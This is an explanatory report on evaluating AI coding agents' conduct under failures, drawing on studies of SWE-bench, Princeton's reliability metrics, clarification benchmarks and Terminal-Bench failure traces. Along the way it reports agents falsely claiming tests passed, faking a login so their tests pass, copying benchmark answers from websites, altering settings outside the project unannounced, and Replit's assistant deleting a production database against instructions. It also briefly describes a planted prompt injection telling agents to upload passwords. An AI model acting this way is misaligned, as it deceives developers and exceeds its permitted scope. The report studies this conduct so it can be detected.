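# Judging AI coding agents by how they stop, resume, explain and refuse to ship when things go wrong

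## Coding agents and what maturity would mean

A coding agent is a language model that reads files, runs commands and edits code in a loop until it ends the task or someone stops it. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are well-known examples. With a chat assistant, the programmer decides whether to paste the text into the project, but an agent works on the project directly, so a mistaken command may run before anyone reads it.

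Most tests of coding agents check whether the finished code works. Before leaving an agent alone with a project, someone also needs to know how it handles failures. Agents misunderstand requests, tools break and budgets run out, and what the agent does next affects how much harm the failure causes and how soon a person notices. Handling these failures well can be called "maturity", though engineers have long used the word for other things.

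### One bug fix, step by step

*Coding agent fundamentals*, a set of 2026 lecture slides from the University of Texas at Austin, describes a routine bug. A developer opens a terminal in the project's directory, starts the agent and types: "Empty searches crash. Make them print no results and return 0." The developer also tells the agent to leave non-empty searches alone and to ask before changing the program's command-line contract, meaning the behaviour that other people's scripts may depend on.

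A coding agent relies on a language model, a harness and an operating system. The model takes in text and produces text, but cannot access files on its own. The harness is the software that runs the model's tool calls, manages its context and enforces limits. Anthropic, for example, describes Claude Code as the harness and Claude as the model inside it. The operating system runs the commands.

The harness begins by building a prompt. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the prompt in Codex, which contains standing instructions, a list of available tools, a note on permissions and the working directory, and finally the developer's request. The model answers with either a message for the developer or a tool call, a structured request to run something. Here the first tool call might be a text search for "empty_query" across the project. The harness runs the search, appends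 the output to the prompt and queries the model again.

Every round makes the prompt longer, and the prompt has to fit in the context window, which is the maximum number of tokens (fragments of text) that the model can use in one call, counting input and output together. One large file or wordy test log can take up thousands of tokens. When the conversation nears the limit, the harness compacts it by replacing the older history with a summary. Anthropic warns that specific instructions from early in the conversation may be lost, and advises developers to keep lasting rules in a project file that the harness sends again with every request. In the search example, the instruction to ask before changing the contract came at the very start, so it could be lost in a long enough session.

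Once the model has found the faulty code, it requests an edit. Depending on the developer's settings, the harness applies the edit, asks for approval or refuses. After a refusal, the model receives a rejection message instead of a result and, according to Anthropic, typically tries another approach or reports that it could not proceed. Claude Code also copies each file before changing it so that the developer can restore it. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* calls these copies checkpoints and notes that they cover only files and cannot undo a change to a remote database or a deployment. In a fuller sense, a checkpoint is a saved state of files, environment and progress from which work can restart, so file copies alone are not enough.

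The agent then runs the tests for empty queries, followed by the whole suite. If two tests fail and fourteen pass, the harness feeds that output back to the model, and the model requests another edit. The loop repeats until the tests pass or something else ends it.

A coding agent's loop normally ends with a message that contains no tool call. The message often answers the request, but Bolin notes that it may also be a question for the user. The loop therefore ends the same way whether the agent has fixed the bug, needs an answer or has given up, and a developer who reads only the last message can tell which happened only from its wording. According to the UT Austin slides, the agent should report its results and any remaining uncertainty, and the developer should inspect the changed lines and the evidence before accepting anything.

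A run can also end when it reaches its budget, a limit on turns, money or time. Anthropic works through a similar repair that takes four turns: run the tests, read two files, edit and re-run the tests, and report. A cap of two turns stops that run before the edit. By the same counting rule, a cap of three would let the agent fix the bug and see the tests pass, then end the run with an error and no final message, so whoever opened the project afterwards would find a working change with no explanation. Without a cap, the loop runs until the model finishes by itself, which can take a long time on a vague request such as "improve this codebase".

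A run covers everything from the request to the final state, and its trajectory is the complete record of the agent's actions and outputs. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* calls these the "trial" and the "transcript", and distinguishes both from the outcome, which is the state of the environment when the run ends. In its example, a flight-booking agent's last message says the flight is booked, but the outcome depends on whether the reservation exists in the database. For code, testers commonly check the outcome with tests hidden from the agent, so that it cannot write its code to fit them.

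As Anthropic points out, grading an agent means grading a model and a harness together, and it is easy to credit the wrong one. For instance, when a single huge file keeps refilling the context window, Claude Code abandons automatic compaction after a few attempts and shows an error instead of looping. Stopping there is sensible, but that behavior comes from the harness, and the same model in another harness might carry on.

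### Four behaviours and five conditions

This report judges coding agents by how they stop, resume, explain and refuse to ship when things go wrong. Stopping means ending or pausing work at the right point, either because further attempts cannot help or because a person or a limit requires it. It includes escalation, which is stopping to ask a person for specific help. For example, an agent might write, "The sandbox blocks writes to this folder; please grant access or name another." A message like "something went wrong" barely counts as escalation because it doesn't say what help the agent needs.

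An agent resumes work by picking up an interrupted or inherited task from the real state of the files and using the original request to judge what remains. It explains its work by saying what it did, what failed and what it does not know, and this account has to match the trajectory. Shipping a change means submitting, merging or deploying it as finished. An agent refuses to ship when it declines to submit the change or submits it only with a statement that it is unverified.

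Each of these behaviors is easy to imitate. An agent can avoid wasting its budget by stopping at the first error message, or avoid shipping bugs by refusing to ship anything. A test has to catch these imitations as well as the opposite faults, such as wasting the budget or shipping bugs.

Five conditions make these behaviours harder to carry out, and the empty-search bug can illustrate each one. An agent has misread its context when it misunderstands the task or the project. It might take "empty search" to mean a search that finds nothing, or trust a project note about a module that someone deleted last month. Tools have failed when, for example, the test runner will not start or the harness blocks access to the file that needs the edit. Planted instructions, or prompt injection, are text placed in material the agent reads to make it follow someone else's orders, such as a comment in a downloaded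 library that tells AI agents to upload the project's passwords. An interruption might be a developer pressing Esc halfway through the edit, a power cut or a handover to another agent. The budget is exhausted if the agent reaches its cap with two tests still failing.

| Failure condition | Behaviour it mainly tests | Behaviour it also tests |
|---|---|---|
| Misread context | Stop, to check or ask | Refuse to ship |
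| Failed tools | Stop, to escalate | Refuse to ship |
| Planted instructions | Explain, by reporting the text | Stop |
| Interruption | Resume | Explain |
| Exhausted budget | Refuse to ship | Explain |

This pairing is provisional, and a couple of the rows are debatable. An agent has little choice about stopping when the harness enforces a hard cap, so the budget row depends on whether the agent has marked a half-finished change as half-finished before it reaches the cap. Planted instructions fit least well, because the right response is often to ignore them and keep working on the bug, which none of the four behaviours describes. The behaviours do cover whether the agent tells the developer what it found.

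### What "maturity" has meant elsewhere

The best-known precedent is the Capability Maturity Model, which the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University began developing in 1986 because the US government wanted a way to assess the firms that wrote its software. *Capability Maturity Model for Software, Version 1.1* (Paulk, Curtis and colleagues, 1993) describes five levels. At the first, "initial", an organisation improvises. At the second, "repeatable", it can repeat earlier successes on similar projects. At the third, "defined", it has a documented standard process that all its projects adapt. At the fourth, "managed", it also measures its process and products quantitatively, and at the fifth, "optimizing", it uses those measurements to keep improving.

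This scale grades an organisation's process for making software, but two of its ideas carry over fairly well to agents. Paulk and colleagues grant that Level 1 organisations frequently produce software that works, though late and over budget, through the heroics of particular people, so a working product doesn't prove maturity. They also tie immaturity to conduct under pressure. In a crisis, Level 1 projects typically abandon their planned procedures, and immature organisations cut back reviews and testing when they fall behind schedule. An agent that skips its last test run because the budget is nearly gone would be doing something similar.

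NASA's technology readiness levels grade the maturity of a technology. According to the National Academies' *NASA Technology Readiness Levels*, the agency introduced seven levels in the 1980s, and a 1995 white paper expanded them to nine. The current table, in NASA's *Technology Readiness Levels (TRLs)*, runs from basic principles at level 1, through a prototype demonstrated in an operational environment at level 7, to successful use in an actual mission at level 9. The exit criterion for each level is a document, from a peer-reviewed paper at level 1 to records of mission results at level 9.

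The insistence on written evidence is worth borrowing. The scale itself would say little about conduct. A coding agent in daily professional use, with full documentation and a support team, could plausibly claim a place near the top of it, and nothing in the software column asks what the system does when its tools fail. (The hardware column does, at level 6, call for a demonstration under critical environmental conditions. The software entry beside it asks for full-scale realistic problems instead.)

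The most recent use, and the closest to this report's subject, is Pack's *The Agent Coding Maturity Curve*, published on Salesforce's engineering blog in June 2026. It describes nine stages that developers and teams pass through as they learn to use coding agents. The first is "tool euphoria", when the demos impress everyone. By the fourth, the "reliability reckoning", developers have noticed that the code misses architectural constraints and that the tests prove too little. Later stages add standard tooling, teams of agents working in parallel, systems to manage those teams, and work that starts on a schedule or in response to an event. At the ninth, "trusted automation and autonomy", an agent completes a whole task before a human reviews it.

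Pack bases the curve on his own experience and on conversations with nearly one hundred developers, and he presents it as an evolving model, so it is best read as an informed practitioner's account. It grades the people and the system they build around the agent. The agent's own conduct becomes a requirement at the last stage, where it must know when to stop, escalate, ask or not proceed. Throughout, Pack also wants "proof of work", including clear explanations of why any task remains incomplete. Together these requirements cover most of the four behaviours, but the article gives no way to check whether a particular agent has them.

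### Grading the agent's own conduct

A maturity criterion here is a stated test of how an agent behaves under a given failure condition, independent of how well it writes code. For the empty-search bug, one criterion might be that when the test runner will not start, the agent tries the obvious repairs, leaves the change unmerged and tells the developer which checks never ran. Someone reading the agent's trajectory can mark this criterion as met or not met, even if the edit later turns out to be flawless. "Maturity" does not refer to character or inner life, and whether such marks should be combined into levels is a separate question.

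A careful team can surround a careless agent with reviews and permissions, which is some reason to grade the organisation instead of the agent. Pack leans this way when he writes that the system earns trust. But the team still has to know which failures its checks must catch, and that depends on the agent.

Agents can also change faster than organisations. Paulk and colleagues estimated that an organisation might need several years to move from Level 1 to Level 2. An agent's conduct can change in an afternoon, with a new model, a harness update or a different permission setting. A verdict on an agent therefore has to name the configuration tested. For the pairing on the UT Austin slides, that means naming Claude Fable 5 and Claude Code 2.1.232, along with the permission settings and budget.

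Searches up to October 2026 found no accepted standard for grading coding agents this way. Anyone who wants criteria has to assemble them from separate studies with narrower aims, most of them 2026 preprints (papers released before peer review). Another person could reasonably assemble them differently.

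## Measuring failure behaviour separately from code-writing quality

Suppose three agents fix the empty-search bug with identical edits. One runs the whole test suite and reports the result. Another cannot start the test runner but reports "all tests pass". The third gets the test runner working by changing a system setting outside the project and never mentions the change. All three get the same score on hidden tests, because those tests run only on the finished code. A maturity criterion has to distinguish these agents, so it must include a measurement that can differ even when the code is identical.

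### What code measures record

SWE-bench, a widely used benchmark for coding agents, scores them with hidden tests. Each task combines a real problem report from one of 12 open-source Python projects with the tests that accompanied the developers' own fix. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that some of these tests fail on the original code and pass after a correct fix, while others pass both before and after, to confirm that nothing else broke. The agent receives only the report and the code. It passes a task only if every test passes, and its score is the share of tasks it passes.

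In code review, a person reads the changed lines and may object to a fix that works but checks for the empty string in five places. Maintainability measures estimate how easily another programmer could change the code later, using expert judgement or proxies such as duplicated code. Both can catch flaws that hidden tests miss, but someone who reads only the final patch can't tell how the agent arrived at it.

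The patch doesn't show whether the agent stopped at a sensible point. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (Mehtiyev and Assunção, 2026) analysed 9,374 trajectories from 19 agents attempting the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, a screened version of the benchmark. For 55 of those tasks, no agent found a solution, and the attempts used 12.4% of the agents' total computing. An agent that recognised after ten steps that it couldn't solve such a task and explained the obstacle would score zero, the same as one that ran for hours and submitted a wrong patch.

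The patch also omits most of what the agent touched. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) recalls that Replit's AI assistant deleted a production database despite instructions that forbade it. If testers run hidden tests on a separate copy of the project, neither damage to a database elsewhere nor a false claim in the agent's final message changes the score.

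The hidden-test score is an inexact measure even of code quality. OpenAI audited 138 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, choosing ones that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. Reviewers found serious flaws in the tests or the task description in 59.4% of them, or about 82 tasks, which is at least 16% of the benchmark. The frontier models that OpenAI tested could also reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem for some tasks, which indicates that those tasks were in their training data. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but retracted the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks are broken.

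Some of the broken tests require a function name that the task never mentions, so they reject correct fixes. Others check too little and let incomplete fixes through. Both errors matter for judging conduct, because the obvious way to check an agent's claim that it finished is to compare the claim with the hidden test results. An honest agent can then appear to be lying about a correct fix, and a careless agent's claim to have finished can be accepted when the fix is incomplete.

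### Running the same task with and without a fault

To separate conduct from coding skill, a tester can run the same task with and without a deliberate fault. The tester picks a task that the agent usually solves, such as the empty-search bug, and records some clean runs. The tester then breaks one part of the environment, for example by preventing the test runner from starting, and runs the task again. Engineers call this fault injection. The model, harness, prompt, permissions and budget stay the same, so the fault is the most likely explanation for any change in behaviour. Both conditions need repeats because the same agent can behave differently from one run to the next. A later section discusses how many are needed.

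Comparisons that hold less constant can mislead. When Mehtiyev and Assunção compared runs on the same task, failed runs tended to be shorter than successful ones. Earlier researchers had reported the opposite, but task difficulty had distorted their comparison, since hard tasks produce more failures whatever the agent does. Mehtiyev and Assunção had only one run per agent and task, so they could hold either the agent or the task constant but not both, whereas a tester who plants a fault can hold both constant.

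The tester then scores every run on its patch and on its trajectory. Mehtiyev and Assunção offer a useful way to record a trajectory, in which one symbol covers both the agent's action and the environment's response. Clean edits and edits that cause syntax errors get different symbols, as do passing and failing test runs. A step count alone would make two agents with the same harness look alike on one Django task, because they took 37 and 36 steps. The agent using Claude 4 Sonnet reproduced the bug, made a single edit and ran several checks before submitting. The one using GPT-4 produced 28 syntax errors and never ran the project's test suite.

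Recording the response to each action matters even more when something fails, because it helps the tester judge whether a retry made sense. A third attempt to start the test runner may be sensible after two timeouts but pointless after two messages that the program is not installed. For the empty-search bug, the tester would check which repairs the agent tried before giving up, whether it altered anything outside the project, and what it claimed about the tests in its last message.

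When an agent cannot repair the fault, nearly all the information is in its trajectory. If the work needs a password that only the developer has, for example, every agent fails the hidden tests and has a pass rate of zero. The trajectory shows whether the agent asked for the password, which is the right thing to do, or wrote a fake login so that its own tests would pass, which is much worse than failing.

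Failure behaviour can never be measured completely separately from code-writing quality. Working out why a test runner won't start takes some of the same skill as fixing a bug, and an agent that can't run tests will probably write worse code. A stronger programmer may therefore do better under faults without being any more careful. Comparing each agent with its own fault-free runs removes part of that advantage, but probably not all.

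### Twelve measures of reliability

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton used clean and faulted runs as part of a broader attempt to measure reliability separately from accuracy, the share of tasks an agent gets right. They surveyed aviation, nuclear power, car manufacturing and other fields where failures can kill people, and found four concerns that recur under different names. They defined twelve metrics to cover these concerns, each scored from 0 to 1, where higher is better.

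| Dimension | Metric | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Whether repeated runs of a task all succeed or all fail |
| Consistency | Trajectory, distribution | Whether runs use the same mix of actions |
| Consistency | Trajectory, sequence | Whether runs take their actions in the same order |
| Consistency | Resource | How little cost and time vary between runs |
| Robustness | Fault | Accuracy kept when tools fail |
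| Robustness | Environment | Accuracy kept when data formats and tool interfaces change |
| Robustness | Prompt | Accuracy kept under rewordings of the request |
| Predictability | Calibration | How closely stated confidence matches the success rate |
| Predictability | Discrimination | Whether successes get higher stated confidence than failures |
| Predictability | Brier score | Calibration and discrimination together |
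| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks without a rule violation |
| Safety | Harm severity | How mild the violations are when they occur |

Three of these metrics bear most directly on how an agent handles failure. For outcome consistency, let p be the share of runs of a given task that succeed, and let T be the number of tasks:

outcome consistency = (1/T) × Σ (2p − 1)²

With five runs per task, an agent that succeeds every time scores 1 on that task. So does an agent that fails every time, because its behaviour is just as repeatable. Four successes out of five give 0.36, and three give 0.04, so a single odd run is expensive. An agent that always solves the same 60% of tasks gets a perfect score, which makes sense from a developer's point of view, since the developer can learn which jobs not to give it. (An earlier version of the formula gave zero to every task on which the runs disagreed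 at all. According to Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the group's public dashboard, four people independently pointed out the mistake, and the group corrected it.)

Fault robustness is the ratio that paired runs produce, capped at 1:

fault robustness = min(accuracy with faults / accuracy without faults, 1)

The Brier score compares the agent's stated confidence, c, with the result, y, which is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure:

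Brier score = 1 − (1/T) × Σ (c − y)²

An agent that is 90% confident scores 0.99 on a task if it is right and 0.19 if it is wrong. An agent that always reports 50% confidence scores 0.75 either way, so a confident mistake lowers the score much more than admitting ignorance does.

Rabanser and colleagues calculate an overall reliability score by averaging consistency, robustness and the Brier score. They leave out safety because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1% would still get a high average.

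They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks. They used 165 questions from GAIA, which require web browsing, file handling and multi-step reasoning. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service desk, and they used only 26 of its original 50 tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in the rest. Each agent ran every task five times under identical conditions. They also reworded the requests, changed data formats and injected faults. After each task, they asked the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100, and a separate language model judged whether the agent had broken any rules.

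Neither benchmark tests coding. GAIA agents can run code but deliver a short answer, while τ-bench agents change bookings and issue refunds. The group lists Claude Code and Codex as future work. It also excludes adversarial attacks, so its figures don't measure how agents respond to planted instructions.

Their main finding is that accuracy climbed steadily over the 24 months while overall reliability improved only a little, with moderate gains on τ-bench and barely any on GAIA. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors, according to the Princeton University dashboard. Agents often failed tasks they had solved on another attempt. They tended to choose similar actions each time but in a different order.

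The confidence results are the most relevant to shipping. Newer models are better at estimating their overall success rate, but on GAIA they have not become noticeably better at identifying which answers are wrong. On τ-bench, for most models, discarding the least confident answers improved accuracy no more than discarding answers at random. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better. If coding agents are similar, a rule such as "merge whenever the agent is 80% sure" would filter out very few bad changes. The models also gave these confidence figures in response to a direct question, and an agent that answers "40%" may still have announced success in its final message.

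The fault results look better, but the test was fairly mild. Most models scored close to 1, and the group concluded that models handle real technical failures gracefully. The injector caused faults in 20% of tool calls, mostly timeouts, server errors and rate limits. In the published pseudocode, however, the injector then retries the call up to three times, with success rates of 30%, 50% and 70%. All three retries fail about one time in ten, so the agent would see errors on only about 2% of calls. An agent that makes ten calls per task would finish roughly four tasks in five without seeing an error. Near-perfect scores on this test are therefore weak evidence of how a coding agent would behave when its test runner stays broken.

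Rabanser and colleagues' view of robustness also differs from what this report means by good conduct. They describe a robust agent as one that retries or finds a fallback "rather than abandoning the task", and their fault metric counts only correct results, so an agent that stops and asks for help scores the same as one that invents an answer. That is reasonable for brief outages, where a retry usually works. But when only a person can fix the fault, the agent should stop and ask for help, and it gets no credit for doing so.

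While preparing the final version, the group also found that some agents had gone straight to websites that host the GAIA answers. An answer copied from such a site counts as correct in any accuracy figure. The group blocked common sites that host the answers, closed two other leaks and reran the evaluation.

### Why the ratio needs its baseline

Fault robustness can mislead when it appears by itself. Take two agents that attempt 100 coding tasks each, first clean and then with faults.

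| | Solved in clean runs | Solved with faults | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 80 | 60 | 0.75 |
| Agent B | 50 | 45 | 0.90 |

B has the better ratio, but A still solves 15 more tasks when its tools are failing, so a developer who picked B for its robustness would get less working code in both conditions. However, anyone who saw only the clean scores would not expect A to lose a quarter of its successes when its tools fail.

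Real agents can also handle faults well while solving few tasks. Princeton University's *Claude 3.5 Haiku* page lists a fault ratio of 0.81 on τ-bench at 42.3% accuracy, which implies about 34% accuracy under faults. The least accurate of the 15 agents on the group's leaderboard solves only 16.7% of its tasks, but it has a perfect fault score of 1.00 because its accuracy doesn't drop when tools fail.

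So a report has to give both the clean and faulted scores, and the ratio is best treated as a summary of them. Rankings can change with the condition in other settings too. The benchmark SWE-Residual found reversals with inherited work, which a later section covers. Listing results task by task also helps, because A's drop from 80 to 60 might mean that it lost 20 tasks, or that it lost 28 and happened to solve 8 it had failed before. The second case would suggest that much of the change is noise.

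Neither the pass rates nor any ratio of them shows what the agents did when they failed. Suppose A fails 40 tasks under faults and admits it in 38 of them, while B fails 55 and admits it in 15. The developer would receive 2 false reports of success from A and 40 from B. If A made 40 false reports and B made 2, A might be the worse choice despite its 15 extra solutions, since the developer would have to recheck everything it submitted. Counting false reports requires comparing the final message with the trajectory and the hidden tests.

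### Whether better models will solve the problem anyway

An obvious objection to this testing is that it may soon be unnecessary. If models keep getting more accurate, they will fail less often, so how they behave when they fail will matter less, and an agent that was always right would also be perfectly consistent.

The Princeton group's data give the objection more support than their headline suggests. Across the 15 agents on the Princeton University leaderboard, accuracy runs from 16.7% to 80.0% and overall reliability from 0.69 to 0.87, and the two rise together closely, with a correlation of about 0.92. The slope is shallow, however. Ten more points of accuracy go with only about 0.026 more reliability, so most of the distance from 0.87 to 1 would remain even if the trend held all the way to perfect accuracy. (It can't hold exactly, since a perfect agent would be perfectly consistent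 by definition.)

As accuracy rises, about three quarters of the gain in overall reliability comes from one component, the Brier score, which tends to improve when an overconfident agent simply gets more tasks right. An agent that always claims to be 90% sure scores 0.59 if it solves half its tasks and 0.83 if it solves four fifths, though it is no better at spotting its own mistakes. This fits poorly with the group's view that accuracy gains don't automatically raise their metrics. The developer still benefits, though, by receiving fewer false claims.

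Consistency also rises with accuracy, but more loosely, with a correlation of about 0.54. Fault robustness is almost uncorrelated with accuracy (about 0.05). This is weak evidence against the objection, because so few faults reached the agents that nearly all of them scored close to full marks, leaving little variation for accuracy to explain. The data therefore can't show whether more capable models cope better with serious faults.

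Rabanser and colleagues accept that the objection holds at perfect accuracy but reply that current models are nowhere near it. In *New Paper*, a newsletter article on an earlier version of the study, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan roughly estimate that an agent doing high-stakes work without supervision would need between 99.9% and 99.999% accuracy before its manner of failing stopped mattering. They concede that a straight-line projection of their data would bring full reliability within three years, but they reject that projection because they expect the step from 99% to 99.9% to be about as hard as the step from 90% to 99%. That seems plausible from experience in other engineering fields, though they say that time will tell.

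Evidence from coding agents points partly the other way. Mehtiyev and Assunção found that the model influences an agent's results and habits more than the harness does. Agents that shared a model agreed on far more tasks than agents that shared a harness, and the gap between harnesses shrank as models improved. Agents that read more of the project before editing and put more effort into checking also succeeded more often. So better models may well have better working habits, and those habits would probably help when something breaks. But these were ordinary benchmark runs without planted faults, so they can't show whether the habits persist after a fault.

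A newer model can also do worse in some settings. Toloka's *GPT-5.6 got smarter then it kept acting* describes a test of 711 office workflow tasks, graded only on the exact final state of a database. At matched effort settings, every version of GPT-5.6 scored between 3.7 and 8.7 points below GPT-5.5, although the stronger version beat GPT-5.5 on seven of eight public agent evaluations. In the workflows that went from reliable success to reliable failure, two thirds of the failures came from an unneeded extra action or a wrong value written to the database. Almost none came from failing to find the right information. This single result deserves caution because Toloka sells data to AI developers and the tasks did not involve coding. It is still a good reason for a team that upgrades its agent's model to repeat the faulted runs instead of relying on a higher public score.

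Reliability also varies a lot with the kind of work. Princeton University's *Agent* page gives GPT-5.5 an overall reliability of 0.79 on one benchmark and 0.89 on the other. That difference of 0.10 is more than half the gap between the best and worst of the 15 agents on the leaderboard, so it is risky to apply these scores to coding, where the group has not yet measured reliability.

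## When the agent has misread the task or its context is out of date

A coding agent can write good code for the wrong task. It may misunderstand the request, draw a false conclusion from the code, lose an instruction during a long session, or rely on an outdated test result. There is often no error message when this happens, so the agent has to check for these problems itself. A reviewer can see from the trajectory whether it did.

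The empty-search bug can go wrong in all four ways. The developer's request was to make empty searches "print no results and return 0".

| Problem | Example | Good response | Warning sign in the trajectory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous request | "Print no results" could mean printing those words or printing nothing | Ask | The agent picks one meaning and never mentions the other |
| Wrong inference | The agent assumes that every search goes through one function | Check | It edits without running anything that could prove the assumption wrong |
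| Lost instruction | A summary leaves out the order to ask before changing the command-line contract | Re-read the request | It changes the contract after a compaction without looking at the request again |
| Outdated evidence | The developer edits the search module after the agent has read it | Refresh | It works from the old text, or reports a test result from before its last edit |

The right response depends on where the missing information is. The agent should ask the developer what they want, since reading more code can't reveal that, but it should look up anything already in the code rather than waste the developer's time with a question.

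### Ambiguous requests

Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Ambig-SWE*, tested whether agents ask for clarification when a request leaves out something important. They took the 500 problem reports in SWE-bench Verified, which human reviewers had judged detailed enough to work from, and used GPT-4o to write a vague version of each. GPT-4o also played the user, answering questions only from the full report and saying so when the report did not contain the answer.

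The six models the researchers tested almost never asked questions when their instructions didn't mention asking. The researchers then told the agents they could ask, with three levels of encouragement, and randomly gave them vague or complete reports. They counted a question about a complete report as needless, and a failure to ask about a vague report as a missed question.

| Model | Encouragement to ask | Needless questions | Missed questions |
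|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Neutral | 8% | 44% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Strong | 3% | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | Moderate | 24% | 9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Strong | 93% | 6% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | Any | 0% | 100% |

Llama asked for clarification on nearly every request and Qwen never did, so neither was much better than chance at telling vague requests from complete ones. A test that used only vague requests would have made Llama look excellent. Testers therefore need to include complete requests too, to catch agents that ask even when they have enough information.

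When the researchers required models to ask questions in another experiment, every model solved more of the vague tasks, with gains of up to 74% over working without answers. Claude Sonnet 4's success rate on these tasks rose to 89% of its rate on the complete reports, while Llama's rose to 54%. These gains may be somewhat overstated, because the simulated user was cooperative and could name the files that needed changing.

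The Claude Sonnet models usually explored the code first and then asked roughly four questions. Qwen asked roughly six, including some it could have answered by reading the code, and got little more useful information. DeepSeek-v2 often asked about implementation details that the person reporting a bug would not know. For the empty-search bug, a careful agent would first check what the program prints when an ordinary search finds no matches. If it prints "No results", the agent probably doesn't need to ask, but it should ask if it finds no hint in the code.

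*CONTRA* (2026) proposes a stricter filter, under which the agent asks only when different answers would make the program behave differently. An earlier method, ClarifyGPT, looked for disagreements between several sample programs but produced many unnecessary questions. *Asking What Matters* (2026), which draws on 700 underspecified software tasks, warns that excess questions add irrelevant material to the agent's context, which offsets whatever the agent learns from asking them.

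The models in *Ambig-SWE* are now old. The best recent evidence comes from *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which contains 100 tasks built from software jobs on Upwork, a freelance marketplace. Each agent questioned a simulated client and then built the software without further help. GPT-6 Astra passed every acceptance test on 67% of the tasks, the highest score of nine models, and scored 87.5% on questions about what the client wanted. But the agents had instructions to clarify important details, so the results don't show whether current models ask without being told to.

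*SWE-Clar* does support asking early. Li and colleagues found that in the real conversations between clients and freelancers, an average of 69.2% of the requirements missing from the original request came up in the first quarter of the conversation.

### Weighing a question against a guess

Suppose an agent's best guess has a probability p of being wrong. Let W be the cost of a wrong guess and Q the cost of asking. If the answer would settle the matter, the agent should ask when:

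p × W > Q

If a question takes the developer three minutes and a wrong guess leads to an hour of rework, asking is worthwhile once the chance of error exceeds 5%. Asking causes a much longer delay when the developer is asleep and the agent would sit idle for eight hours. The agent can then often choose the likelier meaning, keep the change easy to undo, and state the assumption in its final message. It should still wait before doing something irreversible, such as deleting data, because a wrong guess could do enormous harm.

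The same reasoning applies when comparing whole agents. In *Ambig-SWE*, where half the reports were vague, Claude Sonnet 3.5 with moderate encouragement would ask 24 needless questions and miss 9 useful ones per 100 vague and 100 complete reports. Claude Sonnet 4 with strong encouragement would ask 3 and miss 18. Sonnet 3.5's habits would be better only if missing a useful question did more than about 2.3 times as much harm as asking a needless one. If only one request in ten were vague, it would have to do more than 21 times as much harm. A team that writes careful requests should therefore tolerate fewer questions than a team that sends one-line bug reports.

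### Wrong inferences, and how early they start

Many misreadings happen when an agent understands the request but draws a conclusion about the project without checking it. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li et al., 2026) traced such mistakes through 1,794 runs on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks. The runs covered seven models in three harnesses on the same 89 tasks, and 1,184 of them failed. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the annotations, and two people independently reviewed each failed run and settled the final labels.

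Three points were marked in each failed run. The decisive error is the mistake that, in hindsight, determined the failure. Loss of recoverability is the point after which the agent never got back on course. The first visible sign is the earliest output that revealed the problem.

| Point in a failed run | Median step |
|---|---|
| Decisive error | 7 |
| Loss of recoverability | 12 |
| First visible sign | 16 |
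| End of the run | 27 |

Within individual runs, agents had a median of only one step to correct a decisive error, although these medians suggest about five. In 39% of failed runs they had none, while 239 runs stayed recoverable for more than ten steps. Zhao and colleagues point out that "unrecoverable" means only that the agent did not recover, so a person stepping in at that point might still have saved the run.

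In one run, GPT-5 had to build a website inside an existing code repository. At step 2 it tried to move into the repository's directory. The command failed without printing anything, so the agent assumed it had worked. It wrote every page in the wrong directory, and the mistake became apparent only at step 23, when the version-control program reported that the directory was not a repository. Printing the current directory after step 2 would have revealed the problem.

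Another agent, running Gemini, had to create a shared folder under /srv. Its first command used sudo, a program for running commands with administrator rights, and failed because sudo was not installed. The agent concluded that it lacked permission and eventually created the folder somewhere else. But its second command was written to create the folder and then run sudo only if that worked. It returned the same sudo error, so the folder must have existed by then, and the agent had evidence by step 2 that its conclusion was wrong.

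Zhao and colleagues also classified what caused each decisive error.

| Cause | Share of failed runs |
|---|---|
| False premise: acting on an unverified assumption | 30.7% |
| Lack of knowledge about the field or tool | 24.0% |
| Neglect of a stated requirement | 14.9% |
| Sound plan, but poor execution | 8.8% |
| Obstacle in the environment | 8.8% |
| Misread command output | 4.4% |
| Evidence against an assumption ignored | 4.1% |
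| Acting before basic checks | 3.7% |
| Other | 0.6% |

False premises, neglected requirements, misread output, ignored evidence and premature action together account for 57.9% of the failures. By the researchers' definition, the agent could have avoided these errors with information already available to it. The share ranged from 44% to 80% across the 21 combinations of model and harness.

Mistakes were also common in successful runs, 71% of which included at least one error that the agent corrected. A criterion that penalised every false assumption would therefore fail many agents that recover well. It makes more sense to grade what the agent does when evidence contradicts its assumptions.

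Visible error signals appeared in 74% of successful runs and 72% of failed ones. Agents responded to at least one such signal in 92% of the successful runs, but in only 37% of the failed ones before the run became unrecoverable. Part of this difference probably comes from the method, so the gap is weaker evidence than it seems that paying attention to errors separates good runs from bad. A successful run never becomes unrecoverable, so the agent has the whole run to respond, whereas in many failed runs the first signal came too late for a response to count.

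The number of steps an agent spends on repairs is a useful warning sign. Successful recoveries took a median of 5 steps, and failed ones took 12. Once a run was unrecoverable, only 18% of agents gave up quickly. Another 24% kept repairing the wrong problem and accounted for 39% of all wasted steps. Some agents instead invented evidence of success, which a later section covers. An agent whose third repair has failed should probably question its diagnosis before trying a fourth.

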